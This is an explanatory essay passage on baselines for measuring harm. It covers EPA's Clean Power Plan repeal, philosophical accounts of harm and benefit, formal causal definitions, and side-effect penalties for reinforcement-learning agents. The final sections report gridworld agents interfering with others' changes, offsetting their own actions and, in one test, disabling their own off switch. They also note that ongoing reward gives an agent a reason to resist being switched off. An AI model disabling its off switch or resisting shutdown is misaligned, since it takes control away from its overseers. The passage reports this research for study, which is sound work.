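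EPA addressed *N* − *C* in 2019 by arguing that repealing the plan would have little or no effect, because the industry was reducing its emissions anyway. Cheap gas was driving coal plants out of business, and wind and solar power were getting cheaper. The agency had already been lowering its estimates of what the plan would achieve. In 2015 it had expected the plan to prevent up to 3,600 premature deaths in 2030. Events supported EPA's argument about the national total, because by the end of 2019 the industry's emissions were below the level that the Clean Power Plan had set for 2030.

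This is good evidence that the repeal did less harm than the 2018 analysis implied, but it doesn't justify leaving the old plan out of the baseline. If the plan would have changed nothing, *N* equals *C*, and an analysis with the plan in its baseline gives the same answer as one without it. EPA could have kept the 2018 baseline, updated the forecasts and shown that the harm disappeared. Readers could then have seen how much of the change came from new evidence about the power industry and how much from the choice of comparison.

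They would also have had reason to check the claim that *N* equals *C*. The plan set a separate goal for each state, so it could have made a difference in some states even with the national total below the target. Trading between states, which the plan allowed, might have made up for shortfalls in individual states, but only if states agreed to trade. Only ten months earlier, the agency had found in its own modelling that the plan still mattered a good deal.

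The other argument for the 2019 baseline was legal. No power plant had ever had to comply with the Clean Power Plan, and the Supreme Court's decision to suspend it suggested it might not survive, so a forecast that treated the plan as certain to take effect was too confident. EPA's 2010 guidelines, which applied at the time, allowed a baseline to differ from current conditions if a programme was set to expire or change dramatically "even in the absence of the proposed action".

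Those last words are a problem because the main threat to the plan outside the courts was the agency itself. The same guidelines define the no-action baseline as no change in the regulatory programme under consideration, and in 2019 that programme was the Clean Power Plan. An appeals court heard the arguments in September 2016 but put the case on hold in 2017 at the request of EPA under the new administration, which was part of the reason the plan was still not in force in 2019.

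An appeals court struck down the Affordable Clean Energy rule and the repeal of the Clean Power Plan in January 2021. In June 2022, the Supreme Court ruled that EPA had no authority to require the shift from coal that the plan relied on. In hindsight, the plan probably would never have prevented the 1,400 deaths. But nobody could be sure of that in 2019, and analysts have to choose a baseline using what they can know at the time.

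### Adopted, suspended and soon to be repealed

An adopted rule that isn't yet in force normally belongs in the baseline, because the agency has made its decision and firms have a reason to prepare. But a court can still overturn the rule or require changes. In 2008, the appeals court threw out the Clean Air Mercury Rule and sent the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which had been in the mercury rule's baseline, back to EPA for rewriting.

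An agency deciding whether to repeal a rule has to keep that rule in the baseline, because the baseline describes what would happen if the agency did nothing. Leaving the rule out because it is about to be repealed would assume the decision has already been made, and every repeal would appear to have no effect. If the rule contains an expiry date, it should drop out of the baseline on that date. A different rule that an agency only plans to repeal should probably stay in the baseline until the repeal is final, to be consistent with how proposals are treated.

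A suspended rule falls between these cases because a court will decide whether it survives. Analysts can estimate the probability that it will survive and weight the effects of repeal accordingly. If the Clean Power Plan had a one-in-four chance of taking effect, and its absence would cause 1,400 deaths a year, repeal would cause an expected 350 deaths a year. EPA's 2010 guidelines similarly recommend weighting a range of possible baselines by probability when the baseline is uncertain. But agencies may hesitate to publish odds on their own court cases, and a probability that nobody can check is easy to manipulate. Reporting the result for each baseline avoids the odds but leaves readers to judge which future is more likely.

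An agency must use the same baseline for costs and benefits. If it assumes the Clean Power Plan would have taken effect when it adds up what industry saves from repeal, it must assume the same when it adds up the deaths repeal would cause. If the plan was never going to take effect, repealing it causes no deaths and saves industry no money. This test doesn't settle which baseline is right, but it does show when an agency has used different baselines for costs and benefits.

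People who prepare government budgets have a similar argument. OMB's *Development of Baseline Estimates* (2023) tells agencies to base their projections for most permanent programmes on current law and leave out legislative proposals. The law-review article *Basing Budget Baselines* instead defends a baseline of expected policy, the most accurate available prediction of what governments will do. Congress's 2001 and 2003 tax cuts had expiry dates, so under a current-law baseline, taxes would rise and extending the cuts counted as a new cost. If everyone expects an extension, a baseline of expected policy shows little or no new cost. Current law is easier to check, but households and businesses learn more about what is coming from a good prediction. For regulations, current law is the safer default when the agency choosing the baseline also controls whether the rule survives.

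An agency can choose the correct baseline and still miss the harm from a weaker rule if it doesn't estimate the health effects. Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* reports that EPA recently issued weaker limits for waste incinerators than it had proposed in 2024, without estimating the lost health benefits. The agency's guidelines would exclude the stricter limits from the main baseline because they were only a proposal. But EPA had considered them as an alternative, and comparing the final rule with them would have shown how many illnesses and deaths the stricter version could have prevented.

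## Harm and benefit: worse off than what?

In the river example, the company has to pay only for the fish that would have been there without the spill. Many philosophers define harm to a person in much the same way. On their view, called the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone overall if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred, and benefits them overall if and only if they would have been worse off. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson, 2018) describes this as probably the most widely held account of harm.

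In the notation used for the road plan, *v* is how well a person's life goes as a whole and *b* is how well it would have gone without the event. The event harms the person if *v* − *b* is negative. To find *b*, philosophers imagine the world most like the actual one in which the event doesn't happen. This explains how death can be a harm even if the dead feel nothing. Someone who dies at 40 but would otherwise have had 40 more good years loses those years.

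An act can harm someone in one respect, which philosophers call *pro tanto* harm, and still benefit them overall. For example, surgery that saves a patient's life may also cause weeks of pain.

### Worse off than before, or simply badly off

The historical account uses the person's earlier condition as the baseline, so it doesn't require imagining what would otherwise have happened. It has the usual weakness of before-and-after comparisons. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* illustrates this with a patient whose disease is getting worse. If the patient's welfare falls from 50 to 40 with treatment but would have fallen to 20 without it, the treatment harms the patient by 10 on the simplest historical account and benefits them by 20 on the counterfactual account.

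Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version that avoids this result. On this version, an event harms someone if and only if it *causes* them to be worse off than before, and here the disease causes the decline. Immerman objects to causal versions with a case in which you push a pedestrian out of the path of a car, and they fall and skin a knee. The push saves their life, but it also causes them to be worse off than they were a moment earlier. Zhou's definition is about harm in some respect, so it can count the skinned knee as a harm without condemning the push overall. But the pedestrian was perfectly well before the push, so it is hard to see how a historical baseline could count the rescue as a benefit.

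Non-comparative accounts drop the baseline and treat harm as being in a bad state, such as pain or illness. In one of Seana Shiffrin's examples, a rescuer pulls a woman out of a river and breaks her arm. On these accounts, the broken arm is a harm whatever would have happened otherwise. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance* (2012), Shiffrin also objects to treating harm and benefit as mirror images, because preventing or relieving harm seems to matter more morally than providing a benefit of the same size.

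These accounts have difficulty with losses that leave nobody badly off. A thief who takes half of a billionaire's fortune seems to harm the billionaire, who is still rich. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, therefore counts both the loss of well-being over time and the presence of ill-being as harm.

### The golf clubs

The omission problem is an objection that comes from an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, who would have enjoyed them. The Joker then persuades Batman to keep the clubs.

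1. If Batman had not changed his mind, Robin would have had the clubs and been better off.
2. The counterfactual account therefore implies that Batman's change of mind harms Robin.
3. But Batman merely fails to benefit Robin, and merely failing to benefit someone does not harm them.
4. So the account is wrong.

The historical account doesn't count this as a harm, because Robin has no clubs before or after. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, begins a defence of the counterfactual account by limiting what it implies. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, he might have dithered or forgotten about it, and Robin still wouldn't have had the car. So the account doesn't count every failure to be generous as a harm.

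In the golf case, Batman really would have handed over the clubs, and Hanna accepts that he harms Robin by keeping them. Hanna argues that the Joker seems to harm Robin by preventing a benefit, but he does this only by changing Batman's mind, and Batman's change of mind has exactly the same effect on Robin. So if the Joker harms Robin, Batman does too. Hanna thinks people resist this conclusion because they confuse whether an act is harmful with whether it is wrong. Keeping the clubs can be harmful without being wrong, since they are Batman's own property and the harm is small.

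Anyone who denies that the Joker harms Robin can still reject the argument. Hanna suggests they could keep the counterfactual account and add a minimum size for harms. Losing the golf clubs would then not count as a harm, but losing a larger gift still would. If Batman had been about to give Robin a fortune, his change of mind would count as a very large harm, though Hanna would add that a large harm need not be a serious wrong.

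### The victim who would have died anyway

The preemption problem arises when one bad event prevents another. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* describes two rival gangsters with orders to kill the same politician, Paul. The first kills him, knowing that the second would otherwise have done it. We can assume for simplicity that the second would have killed him at the same time and in the same way.

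1. On the counterfactual account, an event harms someone only if they would have been better off without it.
2. Without the first gangster's act, the second would have killed Paul, who would have been no better off.
3. The account therefore implies that the first gangster does not harm Paul.
4. But the first gangster kills Paul, and that surely harms him.
5. So the account is wrong.

In Bradley's version, which has no killer, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball hits him. Hanna replies that the heart attack is harmful in one respect but not overall. It belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of his future, although removing any one of them would not have saved him. If Batman had known that one or the other was about to kill him, he would have had little reason to care which, except that one might be less painful. Hanna takes the same view of cases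 with two killers.

This reply is much less convincing when both harms would come from the same person. In an example from Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have torn Phil's arms off. The counterfactual account implies that the choking benefits Phil. Bradley objects that an attacker could then make an assault beneficial "merely by becoming a rage-filled lunatic" who would otherwise do something worse.

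Hanna agrees that this is the wrong result if Knight could have controlled himself, and proposes comparing a free act with the nearest world in which the agent doesn't freely perform any act of the same type. The type depends on the agent's fundamental intention. Choking Phil and dismembering him are both ways of hurting him. If Knight had not tried to hurt Phil, Phil would have been fine, so the choking harms him.

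Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg reply by changing Knight's motives. In their version, he chokes Phil to stop people speaking in annoying voices. If he hadn't acted on that intention, he would have torn Phil's arms off to stop him writing boring papers. The two acts now have different fundamental intentions, so on Hanna's account the choking benefits Phil again. But Knight's reasons seem irrelevant to whether the choking harms Phil.

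Their second case is more damaging to Hanna's account, because the original account gets it right. The Joker shoots Batman to gain control of Gotham City. If he hadn't shot him, he would have tried to befriend him for the same purpose. If he hadn't wanted control of the city, he would have shot Batman anyway to protect his reputation as a villain. The shooting counts as a harm on the original account, where the baseline is the attempted friendship, but not on Hanna's, where the baseline is the other shooting.

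Hanna anticipated cases like the first, and argues that if the intentions seem to differ, either the agent lacks control or there is really a single, more complicated intention, such as "to steal from Phil or kick him". This reply can defend the account against almost any counterexample, but only because nobody has an independent way to tell which intention is fundamental.

Johansson and Risberg conclude that the problem will recur however philosophers choose the comparison world. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, they propose the Negative Influence on Well-Being Account as an alternative to both the counterfactual and the causal accounts.

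### Worse than nothing

Immerman thinks the counterfactual account needs only a better baseline. On his "worse than nothing" account, you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. Inaction is also a possible baseline for artificial agents.

| Case | What would otherwise have happened | Harm on the counterfactual account? | If the agent had done nothing | Harm on Immerman's account? |
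|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight chokes Phil | Knight dismembers Phil | No | Phil is unhurt | Yes |
| Batman keeps the clubs | Robin gets the clubs | Yes | Robin has no clubs | No |
| You cheer up a friend with kind words | You buy the friend a meal, which they enjoy more | Yes | The friend stays sad | No |
| A gangster kills Paul | The rival kills Paul | No | The rival kills Paul | No |

The first three verdicts are improvements, but Paul's case is unsolved because doing nothing would not have saved him. Immerman replies partly that competing accounts do no better. He also suggests considering several people's actions together. If neither gangster had done anything, Paul would have lived. This works well when two killers cooperate, as in another of his examples, but in Paul's case the rival gangster never acts. It is odd to say that Paul died because of a pair of actions when only one took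 place.

Neglect is also a problem for this account. Someone who adopts a dog and never feeds it does nothing to the dog, and so doesn't harm it. Immerman says that failing to benefit can be a terrible wrong, especially for someone who has taken on a duty of care. The owner's neglect can therefore still count as wrong, though many people would still say that the owner harmed the dog.

Another possible baseline is what would have happened if the agent had acted as they ought to. The owner ought to have fed the dog, so starving it would count as a harm. Immerman rejects this baseline because people sometimes have a duty to harm. If a parent throws a rock at a dog that is about to attack their toddler, the rock clearly harms the dog. But the parent did what they should, so the dog is no worse off than under the moral baseline.

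"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Even breathing in a shared room slightly reduces the oxygen left for everyone else. Immerman leaves open whether "nothing" should mean "virtually nothing" or "neither harming nor benefiting". The first reading requires a judgement about which effects are too small to count, and the second makes the definition of harm circular.

### Comparisons that depend on the context

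Norcross thinks there is no single correct baseline. As Hanna reports the view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than the *appropriate* alternative would have, and the context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. When people talk about Knight's behaviour, they usually compare the choking with leaving Phil alone. A therapist reviewing Knight's progress might compare the choking with what he used to do. Norcross accepts that, on this view, harm can't play a fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross and argues that many facts about who harms whom are as secure as they seemed.

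Immerman objects that the description of Knight's case mentions the dismemberment, which should make dismemberment the obvious comparison, yet readers still judge that the choking harms Phil. If that alternative is inappropriate, Norcross needs to explain why.

Carlson's objections concern the link between harm and reasons for action. If one option would benefit you and another would harm you, you should have some reason to prefer the first. In Carlson's example, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Hitting board 1 wins $1,000, and hitting the ring around it wins $1,200, but the ring is too narrow for you to hit reliably. Hitting board 2 wins $100. If you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring, and if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed everything.

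| What you hit | Prize | Prize if you had not hit it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | $1,000 | $1,200 | −$200 |
| Board 2 | $100 | $0 | +$100 |

On the counterfactual account, hitting board 1 would harm you and hitting board 2 would benefit you, but nobody has a reason to aim for the $100. The transport department and the promoters of the rival plan misled their readers in the same way, by giving each option its own baseline.

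An appeal to context doesn't remove the problem. Carlson imagines a thrower who thinks only about the ring when considering board 1 and only about a miss when considering board 2. In that context the two comparisons in the table are the appropriate ones, but the thrower still has no reason to choose board 2.

The remaining possibility is that harm always involves an explicit contrast, so that no act is harmful in itself. Carlson attributes this view to Norcross, with some hesitation. It handles the darts case, because hitting board 1 *rather than* board 2 benefits you by $900. But giving a stranger $100 then harms them compared with giving $200, and murdering someone benefits them compared with murdering them more cruelly. Since almost any act is better than some alternative and worse than another, nobody could obey a rule against harming people. This is a strong objection to using contrasts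 in a rule such as "do no harm". It matters less to someone choosing among known options, who can compare the results without using the word "harm".

### Asking which alternatives matter

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme tries to explain why only some comparisons matter while still treating harm as a fact about an act. In Thieme's example, Arya has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs. Drug A (red) would cure her. Drug B (blue) would help a little but leave her with a life not worth living, and drug C (also blue) would be worse still. She takes B but would otherwise have taken C, so B benefits her on the ordinary counterfactual account.

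Thieme argues that the important question about Arya's choice is whether her life is close enough to the best available to be worth wanting. To answer it, you sort the possible lives into those more like the best one and those more like the worst. Suppose A, B and C would give her lifetime welfare of 80, −20 and −60. B is 100 below the best and 40 above the worst, so it belongs with C. The relevant choice is then between taking the red drug (A) and taking a blue one (B or C). Taking a blue drug leaves Arya worse off than taking the red one would have. Since taking B is a way of taking a blue drug, it harms her.

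The same reasoning works for Knight, provided that being choked is more like being dismembered than like being left alone. It also rules out counting an option on the better side of the line as harmful while counting one on the worse side as beneficial, which removes Carlson's problem with the darts.

The line between harm and benefit is vague, as Thieme admits, because similarity depends on how a life changes over time as well as on its total welfare. The line also moves when the options change. Suppose an investor can end up with a welfare of 100, 40 or 20, and chooses 40. If welfare alone determines similarity, 40 is closer to the worst option than to the best, so the choice harms the investor. If there were also a fourth option of −100, which the investor ignored, 40 would be closer to the best option and the same choice would count as a benefit, although nothing about the investor's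 life would have changed.

In *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025), Thieme criticises an assumption behind many of these difficulties, namely that the baseline should hold fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do. Knight's readiness to dismember Phil makes the choking look better only if the baseline holds that readiness fixed.

### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a mathematical definition, partly because regulators and courts will have to decide when autonomous machines have harmed someone. They represent a situation as a set of variables and equations that show how each variable depends on others. Every outcome *o* has a utility *u*(*o*) between 0 and 1, and there is a default utility *d*, the level that the person could reasonably expect. An action *x* with outcome *o* harms the person if both of these conditions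 hold:

1. *u*(*o*) < *d*.
2. There is an alternative action *x*′ and an outcome *o*′ with *u*(*o*′) > *u*(*o*), such that doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′.

The default solves the omission problem. Robin had no particular reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is that he has none, and the first condition isn't met. If Robin were Batman's caddy and got new clubs every season, the default would include clubs, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. For the same reason, leaving no tip may harm an American waiter who depends on tips but not a waiter in a country where customers rarely leave them.

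The definition of causation solves the preemption problem. To test whether *x* caused the outcome, an analyst may replace it with *x*′ while keeping some other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If the analyst keeps that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him. The same test shows that the first gangster harms Paul.

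In the main worked example, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take control, but the crash is 8 seconds away. The self-driving car swerves into a safety fence, and Bob is injured. His utility is 0.5 after hitting the fence, would have been 0 after hitting the other car, and would be 1 if he were unhurt. The default utility is also 1.

The first condition holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For the second, we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one. If it had not swerved either, Bob would have been unhurt, with a utility of 1. Swerving therefore harms him. But a stricter version of the definition requires that the alternative would not really have led to something worse. Without the swerve, Bob's utility would really have been 0, so the car does not *strictly* harm him, and the manufacturer can admit the harm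 while still justifying the swerve.

Bob argues that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, there was a third action with a utility of 1, and the car strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which actions were possible, and the definition doesn't determine who is right.

A simple measure of the harm is the default minus the actual utility, which for Bob is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When the default is out of reach, this exaggerates. An operation might give a dying patient a utility of 0.4 when the best possible operation would have given 0.6. Measured from a default of 1 the harm is 0.6, but the surgeon could have improved the result by only 0.2. Replacing the default with the better outcome whenever that is lower corrects this:

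harm = min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*)

The answer for Bob is still 0.5. *Quantifying Harm*, a follow-up by Beckers and colleagues, argues that it isn't always right to multiply each person's harm by its probability and add up the results. A total of 1 could mean that one person loses everything or that a thousand people each lose a thousandth, and a society may reasonably care about the difference.

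### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead. For each patient, they compare the actual outcome *y* with the outcome *y*₀ that the default action would have produced, and count only the losses:

expected harm = the average of max(0, *U*(*y*₀) − *U*(*y*))

Expected benefit is the average of the gains, max(0, *U*(*y*) − *U*(*y*₀)). Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility, so two actions that change expected utility by the same amount can differ in how much harm they do.

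Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. The second cures 80% and kills 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction. The default action is no treatment, and the allergy is unrelated to how the disease would have developed.

| Per 100 patients | First treatment | Second treatment |
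|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Benefit minus harm | 30 | 30 |

Both treatments save 30 more patients than no treatment, but the second kills 10 people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues think doctors should prefer the first, and propose subtracting a penalty for harm from expected utility. If survival is worth 1 and the weight on harm is λ, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.8 − 0.1λ.

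It isn't obvious that patients should want this, because a patient who can't tell which group they are in has an 80% chance of survival with either treatment. The penalty can also lead to more deaths. If the second treatment cured 85% and killed 15%, its expected harm would be 0.075, and with λ = 1 it would score 0.775. A doctor who followed the scores would choose the first treatment, and five more patients in every hundred would die.

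Richens and colleagues also prove a result about machine-learning systems that can't reason about counterfactuals. Whatever such a system is designed to maximise, some changes in conditions will lead it to choose a needlessly harmful action. In the example of the two treatments, a system that has data only on who received which treatment and who survived can't distinguish between them. Its designers could tell it to avoid the second treatment, but suppose conditions change so that the first now causes the allergic reactions and the second doesn't, while both survival rates stay at 80%. The system's data would look the same, so it would keep choosing the first treatment even though that is now the harmful one. The proof shows that such systems will fail in some conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

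Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm on this definition, because the actual and default outcomes are the same. Suppose the default is to follow clinical guidelines. A doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and a very rare reaction leaves the patient far worse off than the illness would have. The doctor has done nothing wrong but has clearly harmed the patient. Comparing the outcome with a default utility gives the right answer, because it doesn't depend on what the doctor should have done. They also point out that the basic definition fails in cases of preemption. The extended version tracks only some of the routes by which an action affects the outcome, and they argue that this gives analysts too much freedom to choose the routes that produce the verdict they want.

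A similar complaint applies to the default utility. Once analysts have named a default action, they can use the causal model to work out what it would have led to, but not what a person could reasonably expect. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage. They describe a hospital whose scanning software is more accurate than doctors overall but misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family's default is the care a doctor would have given. The hospital says that using the software was the best policy, and that the patient's outcome should be compared only with others possible under that policy.

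## Doing nothing as the baseline

Immerman's baseline for harm is what would have happened if someone had done nothing. Computer scientists have tried to build a similar comparison into artificial agents. An agent follows its formula exactly, so their work shows in detail what each baseline encourages. Most of it dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to get as much numerical reward as it can.

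The reward usually covers only the task. If designers reward a robot for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot will break it. Listing everything it should leave alone is impractical outside very simple settings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty for changing the world, so that at each step the agent receives

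*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the resulting state, and *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The deviation measure *d* is the distance between those two states, and the weight β sets the penalty per unit of distance. With a suitable β, the robot loses more by breaking the vase than it gains from the shortcut. A robot whose task is to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

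Subtracting the same baseline from every option doesn't change how the options rank, but ranking them by their distance from the baseline can. The road plan, with 60 deaths, is 20 away from today's figure of 80, and the rival plan, with 50, is 30 away. An agent told to stay close to today's figure would therefore choose the road plan, even though more people would die. When options are ranked this way, the baseline can change what the agent does as well as how people describe the result.

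### Three baseline states

| Baseline | *s*′ₜ | The state it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | *s*₀ | The world when the agent began |
| Inaction since the start | *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world at step *t* if the agent had never done anything |
| Stepwise inaction | *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world at step *t* if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action |

The starting state is a past state, and the other two baselines are counterfactuals. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced the stepwise version in 2019, and Krakovna and colleagues added a variant of it when they revised their paper.

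A penalty for leaving the starting state gives the agent a reason to stop changes that other people make. In one of the paper's examples, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent whose only task is to walk across the restaurant can prevent this by taking the dish off the belt on its way, without any extra steps. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. It comes from the same mistake as a before-and-after comparison of a policy, because the penalty counts a change that would have happened anyway.

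Using inaction since the start as the baseline removes this incentive, since the customer also eats the dish in the baseline. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the designers give the agent 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. If the agent loses β points per step for a deviation and 19 steps remain, it scores 50 − 19β by keeping the vase safe. If it lifts the vase off, collects the 50 points and puts it back on the belt two steps later, it scores about 50 − 2β. Undoing one's own earlier actions in this way is called offsetting. Here offsetting scores higher than keeping the vase safe for every positive β, so adjusting β can't solve the problem. A large enough β would stop the agent from touching the vase at all, but then the vase would break anyway.

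The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which removes the incentive to offset. The agent may be penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, the safe vase is part of the next baseline, so putting the vase back on the belt would be a new deviation.

In its simplest form, however, this baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break whether or not the agent did anything more, so the baseline also contains a broken vase. Researchers deal with this by using inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. They run one rollout from the state after the action and one from the baseline state, then compare the two. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized as soon as it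 drops the vase.

### The gridworld experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated grids where an agent moves one square at a time. They combined each baseline with three deviation measures. Two of these use reachability, *R*(*x*; *y*), which is 1 if the agent is already in state *y* and 0 if it can never get there from *x*. In the discounted version, reachability falls as the number of steps from *x* to *y* grows.

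| Deviation measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*′ₜ) | How hard it is to get back to the baseline state |
| Relative reachability | Average over all states *s* of max(*R*(*s*′ₜ; *s*) − *R*(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0) | How much harder it has become to reach other states |
| Attainable utility | Average over a set of goals *g* of \|*V*₉(*s*′ₜ) − *V*₉(*s*ₜ)\|, where *V*₉ is the most the agent could achieve on that goal | How much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed |

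The researchers also ran versions of the last two measures that count only losses of ability and versions that count every change.

Besides the sushi and the vase, the researchers used an environment with a box in the agent's way. On the shortest path to the goal, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box sideways and can move it again later. For every combination, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β and kept the one that gave the best results by the designers' true standard, which the agent never saw. A badly chosen weight is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

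| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility lead to interference | No failures | Unreachability fails |
| Inaction since the start | No failures | Most versions lead to offsetting | Unreachability fails |
| Stepwise inaction | No failures | No failures | Unreachability fails |

Unreachability fails on the box with every baseline. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the baseline state exactly. The penalty is therefore the maximum of 1 on both paths, just as it would be for breaking one vase or a hundred. This is also why unreachability didn't cause interference with the sushi. The agent couldn't restore the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant and had no effect.

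Agents without any penalty did well in two of the three environments. On a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, they scored 0.8 with the sushi, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. The penalties had therefore caused the interference and offsetting.

Some measures avoided offsetting even with inaction since the start as the baseline. For example, undiscounted relative reachability ignores how long it takes to reach a state, and the version that counts only losses does not penalize lifting the vase off the belt, because the agent can always put it back. But in a fourth environment, where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents using the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled it under this baseline. Agents using the versions that count every change left the switch alone but put the vase back on the belt. No deviation measure passed all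 four tests with inaction since the start. The researchers could not run their stepwise method in the fourth environment, so its success was shown only in the sushi and vase environments.

### When undoing an action is the right thing to do

Two years later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) instead recommended inaction since the start as the baseline. Their reason was a case in which the designers want the agent to offset the effects of its own action. The agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the designers want it to close the door afterwards because the wind will otherwise knock over a vase inside the house.

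Suppose a broken vase carries a penalty of 10 points and every other change is negligible.

| Baseline | Penalty for leaving the door open | Penalty for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction since the start | 10 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting every change | 10 | 20 |

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent loses 10 points as soon as it opens the door, because the vase will break if it does nothing more. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so walking away adds no penalty. Closing the door doesn't restore the 10 points. If the measure counts every change, the agent loses 10 more for closing it, because saving the vase changes what would otherwise happen. With inaction since the start, the baseline is a world where the agent never leaves the house and the vase is whole, so closing the door removes the penalty.

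The stepwise baseline thus prevents offsetting but doesn't account for delayed harm that the agent has already set in motion and could still stop. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the right behaviour depends on whether an effect is part of the task, a distinction that neither inaction baseline captures. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the effects of opening it. The task was to save the vase on the belt, so the agent should leave the vase safe.

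One proposal is to allow all offsetting and design the task reward to protect the task's purpose. In the belt example, the designers could give the agent 1 point for every step the vase is off the belt, instead of 50 points for lifting it. Keeping the vase off the belt for 19 steps then earns 19(1 − β), while putting it back after two steps earns about 2(1 − β), so the agent keeps it safe as long as β is below 1.

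Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of keeping the task complete. Many tasks have no definite end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to stop people from switching it off. They suggest using a causal graph of the task to let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This would distinguish the door case from the case of the vase on the belt, but somebody would have to supply the graph, and the method doesn't yet cover tasks without a definite goal.

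In their review of this research, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) think some short-term offsetting is useful but warn against reversing changes made long ago, because people may have come to rely on them. Suppose an agent diverted a stream ten years ago and families have since built houses on the dry bed. Returning the stream to its old course would bring the world closer to the baseline, but it would also flood the houses.

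The 2020 paper also defines interference exactly. With the task reward set to zero, the agent receives only the extra reward for avoiding side effects. If any course of action then scores higher than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. The paper's own method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only to the extent that they would have been achievable by default. The agent therefore gains nothing by saving the sushi for a future task, because the customer would have eaten it. Agents that estimated the reward with a small neural network interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without this baseline and 0.05 times with it. The experiments compared using this baseline with using none, so the case against the stepwise version rests on the door argument.

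### When doing nothing is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction is sometimes an unsafe baseline. A cleaning robot that stops moving is usually harmless, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver lets go of the wheel. The problem is worst for the stepwise version, in which we imagine the driver letting go at every moment. Inaction since the start can also be unsafe if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

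An unsafe baseline also hides smaller harms. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The counterfactual account of harm has the same problem with the gangster whose rival would have killed the victim anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but such a default is hard to define without knowing the task.

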